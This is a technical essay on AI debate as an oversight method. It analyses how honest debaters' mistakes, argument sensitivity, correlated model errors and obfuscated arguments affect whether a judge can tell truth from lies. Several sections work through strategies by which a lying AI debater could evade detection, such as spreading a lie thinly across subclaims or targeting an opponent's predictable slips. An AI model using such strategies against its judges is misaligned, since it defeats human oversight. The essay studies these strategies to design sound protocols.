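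Honest debaters do better when each argument is a separate piece of evidence. The judge can then add up the arguments' weights, and missing one removes only that argument's weight. Suppose the judge starts undecided, the true side has ten arguments that each double the odds in its favor, and the false side has six of the same strength. If both sides present all their arguments, the odds are 16 to 1 for the truth, or about 94%. If the honest debater forgets one, they fall to 8 to 1, or about 89%. If the claim instead requires ten conditions to all hold, and each is as likely as not, an honest debater who forgets to reveal one leaves the judge at 50%.

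Kovařík and Carey also suggest swapping the order in which the debaters argue, which can reveal an unreliable debate even when the right answer is unknown. If both debaters play optimally and the swap moves the judge's final belief by 0.4, the possible error is at least 0.2. A small difference is less informative, since both orders can lead to the same wrong belief.

Irving and colleagues' proofs concern optimal debaters, but they expect weaker ones to behave as people do in Go, where the stronger player can win from a worse position and a losing player complicates the game on purpose. In a debate, such risky moves would raise both a and b. They propose replacing the win-or-lose verdict with a score, so that a debater no longer benefits from a risky move that worsens its average result. This removes some of the liar's incentive to take such risks, but the judge then has to say how well each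 side did as well as who won.

### When the edge is too small to use

A positive gap is useful only if someone can detect it. With a and b at 1%, one ten-round debate gives the right verdict 91% of the time. The majority verdict of three debates is right about 98% of the time, if the mistakes in each debate are independent of those in the others.

With b at 50%, the prover wins 98.04% of debates when its claim is true and 97.96% when it is false. To tell the two cases apart with a 5% chance of error either way, a judge would need to run the debate on the same question about 330,000 times. (Training pools results across many questions, so it may be able to use a smaller edge than a judge deciding one question could.)

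Honest slips increase the number of runs the judge needs by much more than their effect on the gap suggests. If the prover never slipped, a single lost debate would prove its claim false, and about 3,000 runs would be enough to catch a liar 95% of the time. With a slip rate of 1%, provers with true claims lose about 2% of their debates. A single loss then no longer proves the claim false, and the judge needs about a hundred times as many runs to find out whether it is true.

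## The case that it depends on how sensitive the argument is to single errors

A prover that gets one answer in a hundred wrong may be useless if its conclusion needs all hundred to be right, but dependable if the conclusion needs only a clear majority. People who hold the third view therefore look at the structure of an argument before deciding whether honest mistakes matter. Li and colleagues have turned this idea into a protocol that accepts only robust arguments, and they prove how often it catches a liar. They don't calculate how often an honest prover loses through its own mistakes, but this can be worked out from their rules.

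### Stability and fractional block sensitivity

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* defines *stability* by imagining that some answers go wrong. Take a claim, its q subclaims and the correct answers to them. Now corrupt the answers at random, so that each one is wrong with probability at most ε. The errors may occur together in any pattern. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ times ε. Write z for the correct answers, z′ for the corrupted ones, and M for the agreed rule that turns answers into a conclusion. For every ε above zero, the condition is:

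if P(z′_i ≠ z_i) ≤ ε for every i, then P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε

A low ρ means a robust argument.

Suppose a conclusion holds only if n subclaims are all true (a logical AND), and they all are. If exactly one answer, chosen at random, is wrong, each answer has a 1 in n chance of being wrong, but the conclusion is always wrong. So ρ is n, and an argument with more essential steps is more fragile.

A majority vote behaves differently. Suppose two thirds of the subclaims are true. Overturning the majority requires flipping a sixth of all the answers, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. If a random quarter of the favorable answers flips each time, each one is wrong a quarter of the time and the conclusion is always wrong. So ρ is 4, whether the vote covers a hundred subclaims or a million.

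The definition limits how often each answer is wrong overall, without conditioning on the other answers. An earlier version of the paper used conditional probabilities, which made its main theorem wrong. Chen, Li and Xun, who later designed the new protocol with Brown-Cohen, found and fixed the error.

The corrected quantity turned out to have a name already. In query complexity, which studies how much of its input an algorithm has to read, it is *fractional block sensitivity*. Kulkarni and Tal (2016), in *On Fractional Block Sensitivity*, credit two groups with introducing it independently. Call a set of answers a sensitive block if flipping all of them together reverses the conclusion. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, so that the blocks containing any one answer have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity is the largest total weight that this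 allows:

maximize Σ w_B over all sensitive blocks B, where Σ w_B ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain answer i, for every i

This is roughly the number of separate groups of answers that could each overturn the conclusion. In an AND of n true claims, each answer is such a group by itself, so the count is n. In the example of the 99 papers, 66 support the claim, and 17 of those would have to flip to overturn the conclusion. That gives 66/17, or about 3.9 groups, close to the 4 of the general case. The same calculation for other vote counts shows how quickly a majority becomes fragile as it narrows.

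| Supporting papers, out of 99 | Flips needed to lose the majority | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 |
| 60 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 50 |

Thinking in groups also helps show which honest errors are dangerous. Independent misreadings at a 1% error rate will practically never add up to 17. But a single misunderstanding can affect many papers at once, for example if a whole school of researchers uses a statistical term in an unusual sense. In the worst case, the papers form nearly four groups of 17, and the prover has a 1% chance of misreading each whole group but never misreads two together. It then gets the majority wrong almost 4% of the time.

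*Avoiding Obfuscation* describes stability as a limit on how fast errors can grow in the debate tree, but the limit is loose. Suppose a prover works out its answers from the leaves upward, and each leaf answer is wrong with probability e. One level up, the probability of error is at most ρe, and at the top it is at most ρ^d × e. With ρ at 4 and five levels, that is 1,024e, which is above 1 for a prover with a 1% error rate and so tells us nothing useful. A real prover could do far better than this, but only if its errors are independent, so that they mostly cancel on the way up.

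### Li and colleagues' protocol, step by step

In Li and colleagues' protocol, everyone agrees before the debate on the rule for combining answers, the number of rounds d and a sensitivity limit ρ. Each round then runs as follows.

1. The prover splits the current claim into q subclaims and answers each of them. If the answers don't lead to the claim it is defending, it loses.
2. The challenger calculates how sensitive the conclusion is to the prover's answers. If the result is above ρ, the prover loses.
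3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subclaim at random, using weights that come from the same calculation.
4. That subclaim becomes the claim for the next round. After d rounds, a human answers the last subclaim, and the prover wins if its own answer matches.

The weights in the third step solve a companion problem to the one that defines sensitivity. Give each answer i a weight t_i of zero or more, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and use as little weight as possible:

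minimize Σ t_i, where Σ t_i ≥ 1 over the answers in B, for every sensitive block B

The smallest total in this problem equals the largest total in the other, by a standard theorem about such pairs of problems. The challenger picks subclaim i with probability equal to its weight t_i divided by the sum of all the weights.

With the 99 papers, each of the 66 supporting papers gets a weight of 1/17. The others get zero, because there is no point in checking a paper that the prover already counts against itself. The challenger therefore draws evenly from the papers that the prover counts in its favor.

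The weights matter more when some subclaims affect the conclusion much more than others. Suppose the claim also needs the premise that the papers all measure the right thing. An error in that premise alone can overturn the conclusion, so it gets a weight of 1, and the sensitivity rises to about 4.9. The challenger now checks the premise about 20% of the time and each supporting paper about 1.2% of the time.

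The second step makes some true claims lose. If 50 of the 99 papers support a claim, a majority does support it, but the sensitivity is 50 and the prover fails the check. With a limit of 4, the prover needs at least 66 supporting papers. Li and colleagues defend this by arguing that human judgments are fuzzy, so an argument that would fail if one judgment changed deserves suspicion anyway. Brown-Cohen and colleagues had made a similar point in 2024 with two statistics about a population that answers a yes-or-no question. A few misreported answers hardly change the average, but they can easily change whether the number of yes answers is odd or even, so someone who can't rule out a single misreport has little reason to ask which it is.

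That defense works better for empirical science than for mathematics. A long proof or calculation naturally splits into an AND of two claims, that the first half is correct and that the second half is correct. ρ then equals q at every level, and the protocol saves nothing over checking the whole tree. *Avoiding Obfuscation* suggests optimistically that the relevant problems might divide cleanly, so that debaters could give machine-checkable proofs of the mathematical subclaims and keep debate for questions where evidence accumulates. The prover has to find a stable argument for its conclusion, but one is enough, even if most arguments for that conclusion are fragile.

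### How often the protocol catches a liar

Suppose the prover is defending a false claim. Its answers must lead to that claim, or it loses at once. Let B be the set of subclaims where its answers differ from the correct ones. The correct answers lead to the opposite conclusion, so B can't be empty, and flipping every answer in B reverses the conclusion. B is therefore a sensitive block.

The challenger's weights therefore give B a total of at least 1. All the weights together come to at most ρ, or the prover would have failed the sensitivity check. So the draw lands in B with probability at least 1/ρ, and when it does, the prover enters the next round with another false claim to defend. If this happens d times in a row, the human disagrees with the prover at the end. Whatever strategy the prover uses,

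P(lying prover loses) ≥ ρ^(−d)

With ρ at 4, this is one debate in 64 after three rounds and one in 1,024 after five. A challenger who instead picked uniformly at random among 99 subclaims in each of five rounds would find a single false leaf about once in 9.5 billion debates. One in 1,024 is still a small chance, so the protocol has to repeat the debate on the order of ρ^d times to catch a liar reliably.

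### Why a better protocol would not help much

Li and colleagues also prove that this requirement is unavoidable under certain assumptions. Their proof treats the honest challenger and the judge as one checker, which sees the entire tree and can consult human judgment m times, choosing each question based on earlier answers. If every step of the argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, then changing some set of leaf answers reverses the top-level conclusion, but the checker has at most an m × ρ^(−d) chance of asking about any of them. If it asks about none of them, it sees the same debate whether the claim is true or false.

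The proof builds this set from the top down. No matter how a checker divides its attention among q subclaims, some sensitive block receives at most 1/ρ of it. Each subclaim in that block has its own block of subclaims that receives at most 1/ρ of what is left, and so on for d levels. A checker that reaches the right verdict with probability 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false, therefore needs at least (1 − 2ε) × ρ^d human judgments. For 95% reliability, ρ = 4 and five rounds, the minimum is about 922 judgments.

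The theorem requires the leaf questions to be all different, since otherwise one answer could settle many leaves. It also treats human judgment as a black box, which the checker can question but not look inside. Computer scientists know much stronger ways of checking a computation when they have its code, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the code of human judgment. They leave open whether a milder relaxation would be enough.

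*Debate is efficient with your time* shows that the judge's work is almost trivial when the challenger can see the flaw. Its debaters are all-powerful. One writes down the result of every elementary step in a calculation, and the other points to a step that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads the location of that step and three values, which comes to 23 bits for a calculation of about a million steps. The ρ^d overhead arises when the challenger would have to consult people to find out which leaf answers are wrong.

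For honest mistakes, the important case is m = 1, because each run of the protocol uses one human judgment. In that case, even a flawless prover's guaranteed advantage over a liar can be only ρ^(−d), and mistakes reduce it further.

### What happens to an honest prover who errs

Li and colleagues' completeness theorem covers only a prover that never makes errors. They show that being honest and correct is a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the opponent does. However, a prover can't simply choose to be correct, as it can choose to be honest.

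The following derivation is not in their paper, though it uses their rules. Suppose fair dice draw the subclaim in each round, and the draw has nothing to do with which answers happen to be wrong. An honest prover's answer to any given subclaim is wrong with chance e, so the answer that the dice select is also wrong with chance e. It makes no difference whether the errors are scattered or clustered. There are d rounds in which this can happen. If every such slip costs the prover the debate, then

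P(honest prover loses) ≤ de, approximately

A liar loses at least ρ^(−d) of the time, so the honest advantage in a single debate is at least

A ≥ ρ^(−d) − de

and honesty is certain to do better whenever de is below ρ^(−d). The table shows the error rates below which this holds.

| Rounds | ρ = 2 | ρ = 4 | ρ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 25% | 10% |
| 3 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 0.02% | 0.0002% |
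| 10 | 0.01% | one in ten million | one in 100 billion |

In a one-round debate over a robust argument, an honest prover can be wrong about nearly a quarter of its answers and still do better than a liar, so sensitivity does decide the outcome there. But the honest prover's risk grows in proportion to the number of rounds, d, while the chance of catching a liar shrinks exponentially. With ρ = 4 and a 1% error rate, an honest prover loses a five-round debate about 5% of the time, while a liar that tells as few lies as possible and makes no mistakes loses about 0.1% of the time.

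A real liar also makes mistakes, which helps the honest side somewhat. Three times out of four, the first draw takes the liar to a subclaim that it answered truthfully, and from then on it has to defend true claims and can make errors in doing so. If it errs at the same rate e as the honest debater, and an error is just as fatal, the break-even error rate rises from 0.5% to about 1.2% for three rounds, and from 0.02% to about 0.07% for five. The break-even rate still falls by a factor of about four with each extra round.

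The two-state model of debate in which both sides err gives a much more favorable answer. In that model, the challenger loses track of a flaw with probability b, which equals 1 − 1/ρ under this protocol, so the gap between true and false claims is (1/ρ − e)^d. With ρ = 4, the gap is positive for any error rate below 25%, however deep the debate. But the model assumes that a prover who has slipped is as hard to catch as a liar. This is unlikely to hold under Li and colleagues' first step, because an honest prover who has slipped can lose immediately by answering the next subclaims correctly, as in the example of the prover who remembers too late that 2 is prime.

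### Mistakes that the dice don't cover

The estimate of de counts only mistakes that the random draw selects. An honest prover can also lose before any draw if its wrong answers change the conclusion. By the definition of stability, the probability of this is at most ρe in each round. In the worst case, the total risk is therefore (1 + ρ)de, and the limits for ρ = 4 are five times stricter than those in the table.

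How close a prover comes to the worst case depends on the argument. With 66 supporting papers and independent errors, the extra risk is negligible. With an AND of 99 true claims, a single answer of "false" contradicts the conclusion, and a prover with a 1% error rate gives at least one wrong answer 63% of the time. Fair dice don't protect against this, because the debate never reaches the point where they are rolled. The prover can check its answers against the agreed rule before committing to them. A mismatch shows that there is a mistake somewhere, which the prover then has to find.

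An honest prover can also fail the sensitivity check. Suppose exactly 66 papers support the claim and the limit is 4. If the prover overlooks one and reports 65, the sensitivity is 65/16, or about 4.06, and the prover loses immediately. At a 1% error rate, it will report fewer than 66 papers about 38% of the time, even after allowing for papers it wrongly counts in its favor. If 70 papers supported the claim, the prover could overlook four and still pass. So an honest prover needs an argument well within the limit, or the designers need to set the limit higher than the sensitivity of the arguments they hope to accept. But a higher limit makes liars harder to catch, since it raises ρ.

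### Who draws the subclaim

In the protocol as Li and colleagues wrote it, the challenger draws the subclaim. An honest challenger follows the weights, but the rules don't stop a dishonest one from naming any subclaim it likes. The completeness theorem still holds, because it covers a prover with no wrong answers, who is safe whichever subclaim the challenger picks.

A prover that sometimes errs is much more likely to succeed when the subclaim to examine is picked at random than when a dishonest challenger picks it. Suppose the prover answers 99 subclaims in each of five rounds, with a 1% error rate. If one subclaim per round is picked at random, the prover avoids its own mistakes 95% of the time. If the challenger can spot mistakes and picks the subclaim, the prover gets through all five rounds only 0.7% of the time. Relying on a majority of many subclaims protects the conclusion from a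 few wrong answers, but an honest prover still has to defend whichever single answer the challenger picks, and more subclaims give the challenger more answers to search for a mistake.

A random draw could easily replace the challenger's choice. Anyone can repeat the calculations for the sensitivity check and the weights, and the prover-estimator protocol already relies on a trusted source of randomness. The doubly-efficient debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues doesn't need one. Each debater asks an independent copy of its opponent for a random number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two numbers and keeps only the part after the decimal point. As long as one of the numbers is truly random and the other doesn't depend on it, the result is random too, so a dishonest debater can't influence it. Li and colleagues' proof that a liar loses at least ρ^(−d) of the time still holds with such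 a draw, since it uses only the probabilities.

If the rules let a challenger choose which branch to follow, one that knows where the lie is can trace it down to the leaf and win every time. If branches are chosen fairly at random, the debate reaches that leaf only once in 1,024 times. But letting challengers choose also lets a dishonest one exploit an honest debater's mistake. Random choice is therefore attractive mainly when honest challengers have trouble finding flaws and dishonest ones do not.

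When the draw is random, the second debater has very little left to do. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove the second debater and have a verifier check a single prover. Their protocols for this setting require the computation to be *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. They consider this requirement natural because people make mistakes, and a result that depends on every answer isn't very meaningful. A verifier would also have to check every answer if the output depended on all of them.

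Robustness in this sense is a simpler relative of fractional block sensitivity. Li and colleagues point out that if a conclusion survives errors in a fraction ε of the answers, its sensitivity is at most about 1/ε. For the 99 papers, weighting every paper equally gives a bound of 99/17, or about 5.8. Li and colleagues get the lower figure of 3.9 by ignoring the papers the prover doesn't rely on.

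Chen and colleagues also suggest making fragile tasks more robust by rephrasing a question or asking several people, then taking the majority answer. This helps an honest prover a great deal if the errors are independent. At a 1% error rate, the majority of three independent readings is wrong only about 0.03% of the time. It does less to expose a liar. If the argument is an AND of n claims and each claim gets three readings, a liar can still overturn the conclusion by corrupting two readings of any one claim, and the sensitivity rises from n to 1.5n. The honest side still gains on balance, provided that the three readings don't share the same misunderstanding, as three copies of one AI system may well do.

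### An explicit margin for small errors

Li and colleagues' protocol does not tolerate a wrong answer at the leaf where the debate ends. Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a tolerance into doubly-efficient debate, but for a different kind of error. The prover writes out the whole argument in T steps. Where a step depends on human judgment, the prover states the probability that a person would say yes, and a random draw with that probability determines the answer used in the rest of the argument. The opponent can stop the debate at any step and object to the probability. The verifier then puts that question to people many times and compares their answers with the prover's figure.

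A debate can tolerate an honest debater's mistakes only if small changes in the probabilities have little effect on the argument's outcome. If no probability changes by more than δ, the chance that the whole argument ends in yes must change by at most K times δ. K is 1 for an average over many people, but it can be as large as the number of people when the question is whether an odd number of them answered yes.

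The margin depends on a constant D, which is 150K rounded up. (Brown-Cohen and colleagues write it as d, but it is unrelated to depth.) An honest prover states a probability within 1/(8D) of the true one. The verifier rejects the stated probability if it differs from the human sample by 1/(4D) or more. An honest opponent objects only if the stated probability differs from its own estimate by at least 1/(2D). When K is 1, these thresholds are about 0.08, 0.17 and 0.33 percentage points.

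Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The prover leaves out a study and gives a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in the study's methods. If the opponent objects, the prover wins as long as the share of people who see the flaw is close enough to 75%, which means between about 74.8% and 75.2% when K is 1. To measure the share that precisely, the verifier draws 192 × D² × log 100 human answers, or nearly 20 million. This number doesn't grow with the length of the argument, but nobody could collect that many answers to settle one step. The constants are there to make the proof work and are not recommended settings. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a computer-checked version of the proof, uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt.

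In return, the protocol guarantees that, for an argument of any length, a prover with a true claim wins at least 60% of the time and a prover with a false claim wins at most 40%. The honest advantage is therefore at least 0.2, even if every probability the honest prover states is slightly off. For a deep debate, any bound of the form ρ^(−d) − de is much lower.

The margin does not cover an honest prover that is badly wrong about a few steps. If it says 75% where people would say 50%, the opponent can object and win. The proof allows misses larger than 1/(8D) only with a chance of 1/(50T) per step, which adds up to at most 2% over the whole argument. For an argument of 1,000 steps, that is a chance of one in 50,000 per step. This is as strict as the requirement for facing a foresighted liar, because in both cases the opponent can see every step and choose the worst one. In the model, both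 debaters can simulate human judgment accurately, so the misses come only from bad luck in sampling. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave as an open problem whether approximately correct knowledge of human judgment would be enough.

Doubly-efficient debate also loses the main attraction of recursive debate, because the prover has to write out the complete argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation* gives the example of an AI system that submits a large software change. In a recursive debate, the system would defend only the function that the other side disputes. In doubly-efficient debate, it has to document how and why every part of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. For a tree five levels deep in which each claim has 99 subclaims, the judge would still check only one step, but the prover would have to write out about 9.5 billion leaves. In Li and colleagues'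 protocol, the prover gives 495 answers per debate.

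## Whether a liar can find the honest side's mistakes

A mistake doesn't hurt the honest debater if the opponent never disputes it. In the pessimistic model's ten-round debates, a prover that is wrong 1% of the time usually beats a liar that picks answers at random, but almost never beats one that can foresee every mistake in the debate tree. A real liar falls between these two, depending on how much information it has that the honest side lacks. In self-play training, the liar is a copy of the honest debater's model.

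### A copy may share the false belief

If a model believes that 51 is prime, a copy of it will probably read that subclaim and see nothing to dispute, although 51 is 3 times 17. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how often two models accept the same false claim. Let the models err with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and let φ be the correlation between their errors. Both err together with probability

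p₁p₂ + φ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two debaters have the same error rate e, the opponent repeats a share e + φ(1 − e) of the prover's mistakes. At a 1% error rate, that share is almost exactly φ.

The table applies this to a prover that gives ten answers per round for ten rounds, where each side is wrong 1% of the time. The opponent disputes an answer it disagrees with, or a random one if it agrees with them all. The prover loses if the debate reaches any of its wrong answers.

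| Correlation φ | Prover's mistakes that the opponent shares | Prover's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 39% |
| 0.26 | 27% | 48% |
| 0.36 | 37% | 52% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 83% |
| 1 | 100% | 90% |

Both sides err equally often, so about half of their disagreements come from the opponent's own errors. This hardly helps the prover, because a lying opponent with no better answer to dispute loses nothing by disputing a correct one.

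The two middle correlations are averages that Gorbett and colleagues measured in 15 open models, using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activations. The average was 0.26 for pairs from different model families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. This difference had little practical effect, since two models both accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time if they were from the same family and 8.9% if they were not. With another type of classifier, the gap slightly reversed. Giving the liar's role to another developer's model would therefore not reliably expose many more honest mistakes.

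Copies of a single model probably overlap more than that. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small vision models check wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had written each answer. Each model's odds of accepting a wrong answer were between 2.3 and 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. When a model answered a question again without seeing its earlier wrong answer, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79% of the time. These were weak models on a hard task, so the exact figure may not hold for a strong debater.

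The same pattern appears in text. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models and found that models that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own model family. *QED* (2026), a system for writing mathematical proofs, at first used the same model to write proofs and, in a separate call, to check them. The checker often missed subtle flaws.

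Better models may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) report that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more accurate. This similarity protects an honest prover from a liar, but if both debaters hold the same false belief about the original claim, neither has a reason to challenge it, and the wrong answer is accepted.

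### Criticising can be easier than producing

A model can also overlook an error that it knows enough to catch. The models in *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they seemed to come from someone else. The rate of this blind spot averaged 64.5%. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), appending "Wait" reduced it by 89.3%, which suggests that the models already had the knowledge to correct the errors. A liar reads the prover's answers as an opponent's work, so it would not have this blind spot even if it were an exact copy of the prover.

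Jin and colleagues removed this source of blindness by using a fresh context and hiding who wrote the answer, and the models still favored their own errors. So the liar's position probably helps it find slips of attention more than false beliefs. *Discover and Prove* (2026), on another theorem-proving system, supports this distinction. When its model checked its own work in number theory and algebra, minor computational errors fell from nine to four. In combinatorics, the model often misread the problem or imagined conditions that weren't there, and checking did little to correct these errors.

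A recursive debate may still expose a misunderstanding by narrowing the question. Jin and colleagues tried something similar by reducing a disputed answer to the smallest visual difference that would settle it, then having the model look for that difference without seeing either answer. This caught 23.9% of the wrong answers that the model had accepted, but it also overturned 12.1% of the right ones. Those false alarms would be a serious problem in a medical setting, but a liar who is already defending a falsehood can tolerate them.

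Chance also matters, because two copies of a model don't always notice the same things. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text and had models review them. When the same model reviewed a piece twice in fresh sessions, only about half of the errors it found appeared in both reviews. Two such reviews together caught 42.7% of the planted errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%, though the other model may have been the better reviewer. The study is small, and Song could not verify some of the records for the same-model reviews. Still, a liar that can reread the prover's answers several times before choosing one will probably find more mistakes than it would in a single reading.

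Training a model specifically to criticise makes a bigger difference. In *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025), a model that wrote and assessed a proof in a single response tended to call the proof correct even when a separately trained verifier easily found flaws in it. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models became much better at judging their own solutions after training on that task. A debater whose reward depends on finding its opponent's mistakes gets this kind of practice in every debate.

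The liar may only need to learn which kinds of answer are often wrong, without recognising individual mistakes. Suppose an honest prover gets 1% of its answers wrong, and half of those mistakes fall in a recognisable 5% of its answers, such as those that involve converting units. These answers are then wrong 10% of the time. A liar that disputes an answer of that kind whenever there is one, and otherwise picks at random, wins 36% of ten-round debates with ten answers per round, compared with 10% for a liar that always picks at random. The liar could learn this strategy from reward alone, much as the opponents that Wang and colleagues trained learned to beat a superhuman Go program without playing Go well.

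Who made the remaining mistakes also affects how hard they are to find. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which tests how well models check advanced mathematics step by step, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's solutions and found them more easily in those of the weaker Claude Sonnet 4. An honest debater that improves may therefore benefit both from making fewer mistakes and from making ones that are harder to spot.

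### When the honest side cannot find the flaw

Obfuscated arguments reverse the situation, because here the honest challenger is the one who can't locate a flaw.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. A computer can quickly show that a number is not prime without finding any of its factors, but no fast method for finding the factors of a number like this is publicly known. Suppose a liar claims that RSA-2048 is prime and supports the claim with two statements:

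- it has no prime factor smaller than some number X, and
- it has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater has run the primality test, so it knows that at least one of these statements is false. To tell which, it would have to know something about where the factors lie. If it could tell reliably in every round, it could factor the number. The liar doesn't know which statement is false either.

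RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, exactly one of which is below its square root, so the liar only has to deny that there is a prime factor in that range. Narrowing the range to a single number by halving it takes about a thousand rounds. The judge could then check that number with one division, but a challenger who guesses which half contains the factor in each round has almost no chance of reaching it.

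The honest debater's own argument consists of the test result and a proof that the test works. The liar can answer it in the same words, saying that some step must be wrong but that it can't tell which. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that checking the proof is far easier than factoring, so the liar's failure to find an error is evidence that the proof is correct. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, and saw no such easy way to tell the two sides apart in those cases.

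A debater's failure to find a flaw is evidence that none exists only if the debater could have found one. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that the challenger test this by giving the prover related subproblems with secretly planted solutions. For example, the challenger could multiply two large primes and ask the prover to factor the product. A prover that can't do so is not justified in claiming that a range contains no factors. According to the post, this test works only in some cases, because a challenger cannot always plant a solution.

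### How prover-estimator debate works

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* removes the need for the second debater to locate the flaw. This debater, the *estimator*, only has to give the probability that each subclaim is true, and the prover looks for probabilities that are wrong.

At the start, the prover says whether the original claim is true, and the estimator gives the probability that it is. A trusted source of randomness draws "yes" with that probability and "no" otherwise, and the prover earns a small reward if the draw matches its answer. Each round then runs as follows.

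1. The prover bets that the estimator's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. The prover splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The random source draws one combination, and the agreed rule turns it into a conclusion about the current claim. The prover gains if this conclusion differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction of the bet, and loses if it differs in the other direction. A bet of "about right" pays nothing either way.
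5. The prover chooses one subclaim, which becomes the current claim.

After the last split, the prover bets once more and the judge decides the remaining subclaim. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. The opening reward is ρ^(−(d+1)), where ρ is the stability limit, which bounds how much errors in the subclaims can affect the conclusion. The reward then grows by a factor of ρ at each stage, reaching 1 when the judge decides.

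In the factoring example, the estimator has run the primality test and gives the claim "RSA-2048 is prime" a probability near zero. When the prover splits the claim in two by range, the estimator gives a 50% chance each to the factor being only in the lower range and only in the upper range. The original claim is false in every draw, consistent with the estimator's first probability, so the prover gains nothing by betting against it.

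The estimator now gives each statement a 50% chance of being true, although one is true and the other false, so both estimates are off by 50 percentage points. But the prover has to bet on whether an estimate is too high or too low, and since it can't factor the number either, it will be right only half the time.

Splitting the range further doesn't help the prover. Suppose a judge could decide whether the factor is there after ten splits. The remaining range would contain the factor about once in 1,024 debates, so the estimator would give "no factor here" a probability of 1,023/1,024. If the prover bets that this probability is too low, it nearly always gains 1/1,024 but loses 1,023/1,024 about once in 1,024 debates, so its average gain is zero.

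The joint probabilities in step 3 come from the July 2026 version of the protocol. In the original protocol, described in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), the estimator could give each subclaim a probability conditional on the earlier subclaims being true. Conditional probabilities can differ greatly from overall ones. For example, if the lower range contains no factor, the upper range must contain one, so "no factor in the upper range" has a conditional probability of zero but an overall probability of 50%. The 2025 paper's faulty definition of stability relied on such conditional probabilities.

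### Why the rewards have to grow

A dishonest estimator could try to defeat a true claim by spreading its lie across subclaims so that each error is small. Suppose ρ = 4, there are two rounds of splitting, and the estimator gives the true claim a probability of 20%, which is 80 points too low. Its probabilities for the subclaims must also imply 20%, or the prover will win the first bet. Because ρ is 4, errors of 20 points on the important subclaims can be enough. After the next split, errors of 5 points can be enough.

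An honest prover bets "too low" every time and picks the subclaim with the worst estimate at each step. The judge then rules that the last subclaim is true. The estimator gave it a 95% probability, so the prover gains 0.05 at the full stake of 1. The estimator's original lie reduced the prover's expected opening reward by only 80% of 1/64, or 0.0125. The prover's total expected reward is therefore about 0.053, compared with 1/64, or about 0.016, against a truthful estimator.

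The estimator can shrink its error by a factor of up to ρ each round, and the stakes grow by the same factor to cancel this out. If the argument were less stable than the protocol assumes, the estimator could shrink its error faster than the stakes grew, and could gain by lying about a true claim.

### What the theorem asks of each side

The main theorem in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* has two parts. Its completeness guarantee concerns a prover that answers every question in the argument correctly on all but a share γ of inputs, where an input is an original question put up for debate. The argument must also be ρ-stable on all but a share γ of inputs. The prover then has a strategy that, on at least 1 − 2γ of inputs, earns an expected reward of at least

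ρ^(−(d+1))

against any estimator, however powerful.

The soundness guarantee holds for every prover, honest or not, and doesn't require a stable argument. For any chosen margin η above zero, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average reward over all inputs to

P(prover's answer to the original question is correct) × ρ^(−(d+1)) + η

A prover that is always wrong can therefore earn at most η on average. With ρ = 4 and five rounds, a flawless prover earns at least 1/4,096, so η must be much smaller than 1/4,096 for the difference between their rewards to be noticeable.

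The size of the estimator this requires grows in proportion to 1/η² and to q × 2^(3q). The second factor is about ten billion for ten subclaims, because the estimator has to cover every combination of answers. The protocol therefore suits arguments that split into a few parts at a time, and couldn't handle 99 published papers in one step. The guarantee also holds only on average over inputs, whereas the protocol of Li and colleagues gives its challenger a chance of catching the lie on every question.

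The theorem allows the estimator far more error than the prover. An honest estimator may be wrong about every subclaim, as in the factoring example, so long as the prover can't predict in which direction. The prover can exploit only systematic errors. If the estimator were consistently too confident about claims in chemistry, for example, the prover could learn to bet "too high" on them and win.

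The theorem requires an honest prover to be right throughout the tree on most inputs, rather than allowing it an error rate per step. An input with one wrong answer anywhere in its tree counts towards γ as much as an input with every answer wrong, so γ depends on how mistakes are spread across inputs. Suppose a prover gets everything wrong on 1% of inputs and nothing wrong on the rest. Its average error rate and γ are both 1%. If its arguments are stable often enough, the theorem covers 98% of inputs.

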